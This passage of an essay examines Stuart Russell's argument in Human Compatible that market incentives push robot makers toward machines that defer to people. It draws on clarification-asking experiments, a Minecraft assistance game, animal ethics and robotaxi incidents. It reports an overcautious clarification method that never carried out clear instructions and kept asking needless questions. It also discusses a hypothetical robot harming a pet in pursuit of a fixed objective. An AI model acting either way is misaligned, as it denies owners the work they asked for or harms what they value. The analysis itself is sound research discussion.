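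CATWAY lowers the cost but interrupts the owner more often. In the household test, it asked the owner about 29% of instructions and carried out 72% of the clear ones, compared with 23% and 92% for the plain prompt.

A simpler version, which asked the model ten times whether an instruction was clear and relied on the vote alone, was too cautious in two of the six set-ups. In those two, it never carried out a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote left its confidence just short of the threshold. One of them produced 42 unanimous "clear" votes in the new robot settings, all correct, and the system asked a needless question every time.

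These decisions were about written instructions, with scripted replies and no moving robot. Russell's robot also has to recognize that it should ask about its own plan, since nobody has told it to cook the cat.

### Learning without asking

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, tested whether a program could play a large assistance game. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Theirs had more than 10^400, each a different design for a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the design. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose a point for each mistake.

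A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because almost every block it placed early in training was wrong. AssistanceZero, the group's own method, learns to predict the design and the person's next moves, then searches for helpful actions. Working with a simulated partner, it built about 26% of each house and cut the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

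The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it learns by watching the player and from corrections. When it built some walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This works because a wrong block loses only one point and is easy to remove. A robot that learned about cats from this kind of correction would have to cook one before anyone corrected it. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results don't show what happens when a person wants something the prior rules out.

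### If the family says yes

If the parent answers the phone, understands the question and says yes, Russell's robot has good reason to cook the cat. It must also consider other people's feelings, since his first principle covers human preferences in general and he proposes, as a starting point, treating everyone equally. But if nobody else minds, nothing in the three principles would stop the robot from cooking the cat.

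Russell doubts that machines should care more about animals than people do. In a note to page 174, he adds that giving every living animal equal weight would be catastrophic, because Antarctic krill outnumber people by fifty thousand to one. If machines instead gave animals as much weight as people already do, he says, the result would be the same as serving human preferences alone.

The objection is that the cat's interest in staying alive matters whether or not anyone cares about it. The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which says that similar suffering matters equally whatever the species. The krill example doesn't refute this principle, because the principle gives equal weight to similar interests, not to every living creature, and a krill may have very slight interests or none. Russell's other argument assumes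 that existing human concern is the right measure, which is the point in dispute.

Russell's position is easier to defend as a view about who should control machines than as one about what cats are worth. A manufacturer that accepted Singer's principle could build in a large enough penalty for the cat's death. But the robot would then overrule its owners because of values its maker had installed, which Russell wants to avoid.

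## Would one cooked cat ruin the robot industry?

Russell expects the fear of a scandal to push manufacturers towards building robots that defer to people. His argument in *Human Compatible* works only if one firm's scandal could ruin every maker, and the makers foresee this and respond by policing one another. He thinks customers will push the same way, because a robot that defers to them can do far more kinds of things than one with a fixed objective. He adds that the incentive operates long before human-level AI and "will only strengthen over time".

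### Can one failure end an industry?

Nuclear power is the best evidence for the claim. Russell uses it on page 157 for another purpose, to show that people lose the benefits of a technology if they don't control its risks. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to. Since 1990, he writes, new plants have opened at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. Cost may explain some of that fall, but the public clearly can punish a whole industry for one operator's failure. Still, three accidents in 32 years shrank the nuclear industry without closing it. Two worse accidents also followed Three Mile Island, even though every operator knew by then what an accident could do to the business.

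Self-driving cars are more like household robots, because competing firms build them, they work among the public, and their accidents make news. Russell uses them only to illustrate the danger of a race between firms, but their record since 2018 also allows a rough check of whether one accident can end an industry.

In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. GM reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million to $12 million in a settlement, according to Crisolago at Moneywise, and later closed its robotaxi division. Neither source separates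 the effect of the crashes from other reasons for closing, such as the expense of running a robotaxi service.

The rest of the industry carried on. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix two years after the Uber death. In Los Angeles its cars covered 140,000 miles without a human driver in 2023 and about 5 million in 2024, the year after the Cruise accident.

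A Waymo car also killed a real cat in October 2025. The cat, KitKat, lived at a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said that KitKat had darted under the car as it pulled away, sent its sympathies and promised a donation to an animal rights organisation, according to Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat Mission bodega cat* (2025). The story went viral, and a city supervisor called for legislation to let voters decide whether robotaxis could operate locally, as KQED's *San Francisco supervisor calls for robotaxi reform after Waymo kills neighborhood cat* reports.

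Waymo kept growing, and began offering freeway trips in California the next month. Later one of its cars hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* also reports that Waymo was about to start serving San Francisco's airport.

KitKat's death is weaker evidence against Russell than it looks, because human drivers also cause that kind of accident. A robot that cooks a cat has picked it out and caught it, and people would compare the robot with a babysitter, who wouldn't do that. Waymo can also cite a good safety record. Teoh and colleagues read the accident reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than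 human drivers in the same areas. A household robot mostly saves its owner some chores, so its maker would have a weaker defense if it killed a cat.

A cooked cat could therefore do more commercial damage than KitKat's death did, but the car accidents suggest the damage would be narrower than Russell predicts. The robot's maker might well go out of business, and its rivals might have a bad year and then take over its customers.

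### What stopped Waymo on the freeways

A company can also lose part of its business without hurting anyone. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department acted because three cars had entered a closed freeway construction area and another had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and didn't always stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls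 On The Same Day*).

City rides continued, at more than half a million a week. So the regulator stopped one part of one firm's service.

The ban partly supports Russell, because a good average safety record didn't protect Waymo from the consequences of a few alarming failures. Waymo says that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

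But Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents. It made changes and brought the rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The company had a strong commercial reason to fix this fault, but didn't. California will now lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which is a stricter test than whether customers keep buying rides.

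### Why firms might be careless anyway

Even if one cooked cat could ruin every robot maker, each maker would bear only part of the loss. Suppose makers of household robots will earn $10 billion in future profits, and one firm expects a tenth of that. The firm could spend $50 million to cut the chance of its robots causing an industry-ending scandal by two percentage points. That precaution is worth $200 million to the industry but only $20 million to the firm, so the firm is better off skipping it.

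This is why Russell's argument depends on industry groups. The other firms stand to lose the remaining $9 billion, so they have a strong reason to make the careless firm pay for the precaution. If the scandal would ruin only the careless firm, that firm would still risk losing its $1 billion, but its rivals would have little reason to police it and might even gain from its collapse. The record of self-driving cars is closer to this second case, although rivals do suffer when the public loses confidence in all driverless cars.

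Competition to be first makes carelessness even more attractive. If skipping the precaution lets the firm launch early and take 30% of the market instead of 10%, it gains $2 billion. It also takes on an extra 2% chance of losing $3 billion, an expected loss of $60 million.

Russell sees this danger himself. Under the heading "Reasons for Caution", on pages 181 and 182, he describes the race to release self-driving cars. The first company to succeed gains a large share of the market, and then more data, which it can use to improve its cars faster than anyone else. A ride-hailing company such as Uber would quickly go out of business if another firm had driverless taxis first. Russell writes that caution and careful engineering then seem to matter less than "snazzy demos, talent grabs, and premature rollouts". The risk of being ruined by carelessness does little to deter a company that expects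 to be ruined anyway if it is slow.

Russell quotes the biologist Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. Berg advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it will be too late once corporate scientists dominate the research. Russell adds that countries race each other, as companies do. He says a race to build human-level AI before anyone can control it is a negative-sum game, meaning the players lose more in total than they win.

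Russell's main evidence that firms were already cooperating is the Partnership on AI, whose members in 2019 included nearly all the leading technology companies. They had agreed to work together to make AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and to keep it within secure limits. Russell also says that, to his knowledge, all the major companies were publishing their safety research openly.

This is evidence of good intentions, but his argument requires enforcement. He names no standard that the Partnership had enforced and no penalty for a member that broke its promise. On the next page he concedes that anyone who has followed self-driving cars may find these promises "less than reassuring".

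### Cheaper ways to avoid the headline

A firm that fears the headline about a cooked cat can forbid its robots to cook pets instead of building the robot Russell recommends, one that is uncertain about human preferences. Such a rule wouldn't prevent other harms that matter to the family. But to protect its business, the firm has to prevent only the failures that would make the news, and a list of rules covering pets, children and fires might prevent most of those. Russell doesn't consider this option when he sets out the economic argument.

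Customers might even prefer the robot with the list, because they would notice every day that it interrupted them less. They would discover its lack of uncertainty only when something went wrong that the list didn't cover. Russell is probably right that people want a robot that accepts correction, but a firm can provide a stop button and a complaints line without changing what the robot tries to maximise.

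Another option is to have a person control the robot, as the Norwegian-American company 1X does. Its humanoid household robot, NEO, is on sale for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) (roughly, "Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch"). Under the business plan described in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), AI handles some of the tasks and remote staff do the rest, while the company collects data in people's homes and gradually makes the robot more autonomous.

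NEO doesn't need to understand sentimental value, because its human operator knows not to cook the cat. The robot defers to a person, much as Russell wants, but that person works for the manufacturer and doesn't know the family. This protection shrinks as the company automates more of the work.

A household-robot industry hardly exists yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers around the world installed about 20,000 humanoid robots of all kinds in 2025. Zhou puts the number actually working in the low thousands and says people bought most of the others for entertainment.

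Russell claims that the incentive will only grow, but the market is still small, and the incentive could move either way as sales rise. The makers will have more money to lose, and the industry will also become harder to destroy. Someone who relies on a robot to lift an elderly parent out of bed won't give it up because another company's robot cooked a cat in another city. The chance of a total collapse could therefore fall while the losses from one rise.

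The answer also depends on the kind of harm. A roasted cat is easy to photograph, and everyone knows whose robot did it. On pages 8 and 9, Russell describes a harm from social media that is much harder to see. He argues that companies designed algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to change people's preferences so that their clicks became easier to predict. He blames this for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. He doesn't prove these large claims there, but if they are even partly true, social media companies did far more damage by pursuing a badly chosen objective than a robot would by cooking a cat, and they made a great deal of money doing it.

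Small, embarrassing failures may well teach companies a lot before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. But companies might learn to write better lists and hire more operators, and neither would help much with a machine that can find plans its makers never thought of. Russell wants mathematical proof that the machines will be safe, and doesn't rely on the market to make them so. He opens the next chapter of the book, on page 184, by saying that good intentions, industry codes, legislation and economic incentives "are not enough" when the future of humanity is at stake, because all of them can fail and often do.
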